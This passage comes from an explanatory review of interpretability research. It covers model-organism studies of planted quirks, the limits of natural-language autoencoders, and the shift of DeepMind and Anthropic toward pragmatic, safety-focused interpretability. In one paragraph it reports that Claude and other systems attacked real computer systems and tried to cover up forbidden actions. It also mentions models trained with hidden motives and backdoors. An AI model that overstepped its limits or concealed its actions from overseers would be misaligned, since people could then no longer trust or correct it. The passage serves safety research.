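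All such results depend on how the test models are trained. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to have one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the J-lens still varied greatly in how well they revealed the same quirk. Most test models get their quirk from extra training at the end, on data devoted to it. When the researchers instead mixed the quirk into the model's normal preference training, it was often harder to find. It was usually even harder to find in models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers.

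Unwanted behaviour in a real model probably arises more like the mixed-in quirks than like those added by special training at the end. The model in the hidden-motive game learned its motive from synthetic documents and further training aimed at it, so the game may make NLAs look better than they would be in practice. The size of the effect in a frontier model is unknown, because the models in this study had only about a billion parameters.

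### Full understanding or practical use?

Much of the field began with the hope of reverse engineering whole networks by breaking them into understandable parts and explaining how those parts produce the behaviour. Two leading teams have since moved away from that as their main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that the Google DeepMind team would instead work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well and where its skills give it an advantage. The team would measure progress on proxy tasks, smaller tasks with a clear result that stand in for the real problem. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda also stresses that these tasks should address safety problems in today's models.

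Anthropic described a similar change a year later. Lindsey writes that the team now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that written reasoning has become less useful for monitoring models. Another is that Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Anthropic still plans to do basic research on how models think and how training generalises.

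One reader replied to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the most important breakthroughs rarely come with a plan for their use. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their theories would change, especially before they had developed them. This is a good reason not to judge all research by its results within a year or two, but it doesn't show that reverse engineering a language model will lead to such a breakthrough.

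Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give a more concrete reason to keep studying mechanisms. An NLA can't show which part of a vector led to a statement, how the model computed it, or whether the verbalizer made it up. It may also miss anything the model can't put into words. For example, a model with a backdoor may be unable to describe its trigger, even when methods that examine its mechanisms can detect it.

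The pragmatic approach has its own weakness, because it depends on proxy tasks that resemble the real problem. Szablewski and colleagues' results suggest that many current ones do not, since a method can look good or bad depending on the test model's training. The language-switching case avoids this weakness because nobody had planted the fault and the researchers could check the explanation against the training data.
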